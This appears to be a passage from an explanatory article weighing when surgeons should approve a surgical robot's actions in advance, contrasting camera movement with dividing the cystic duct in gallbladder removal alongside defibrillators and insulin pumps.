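| | Defibrillator shock | Insulin adjustment | Moving the camera | Dividing the cystic duct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after someone has exposed the duct |
| Measurable signal | Time between heartbeats | Glucose under the skin | Position of the instrument in the picture | No single reading identifies the duct |
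| Is approval practical? | No, it comes too late | No, there are too many changes | No, it would interrupt constantly | Yes, the surgeon can pause |
| Evidence | Large trials, decades of use | Trials, about ten years of use | FDA-cleared product | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | No | Partly, by eating sugar | Usually | No |

If a robot moves the camera 300 times in an operation and the surgeon takes two seconds to approve each move, the approvals add ten minutes and prevent very little harm. Supervising the moves live adds almost no work, because the surgeon is already looking at the picture and will notice at once if it shows the wrong place. But the camera should stay still while an instrument is cutting, because losing sight of it could be dangerous. With scissors, this means waiting until they have opened again.

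The same reasoning favours prior approval for the duct. Suppose the robot chooses the wrong tube in 5 of 1,000 operations, and the surgeon catches four of those errors by spending 30 seconds on each operation. The checks take about eight hours, or roughly two hours for each serious injury prevented, which few patients would think too long.

The surgeon has to give approval before the first clip, since clipping the wrong tube can also cause harm, and should check again before any cut. The surgeon also needs to look at more than the robot's label. In the standard check, surgeons clear away the tissue around the tubes, separate the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirm that only two structures enter the gallbladder.

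In Medical Design Briefs, Krieger describes a design that would allow such approval, in which the robot can announce that it is about to clip the artery and the surgeon can confirm or tell it to clip the duct first. He expects robots to take over suction and holding tissue in the next few years, well before gallbladder removal. Jeff Jopling, another of SRT-H's developers, compares this gradual approach to how trainee surgeons master different parts of an operation at different rates (The Robot Report).

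The right oversight for the bile duct could change if the robot had something more definite to measure than the duct's appearance. Surgeons can already inject a dye that makes bile ducts glow under near-infrared light, which might provide that signal. But the glow doesn't pass well through thick, inflamed tissue, so the signal would be weakest in many of the patients at greatest risk.
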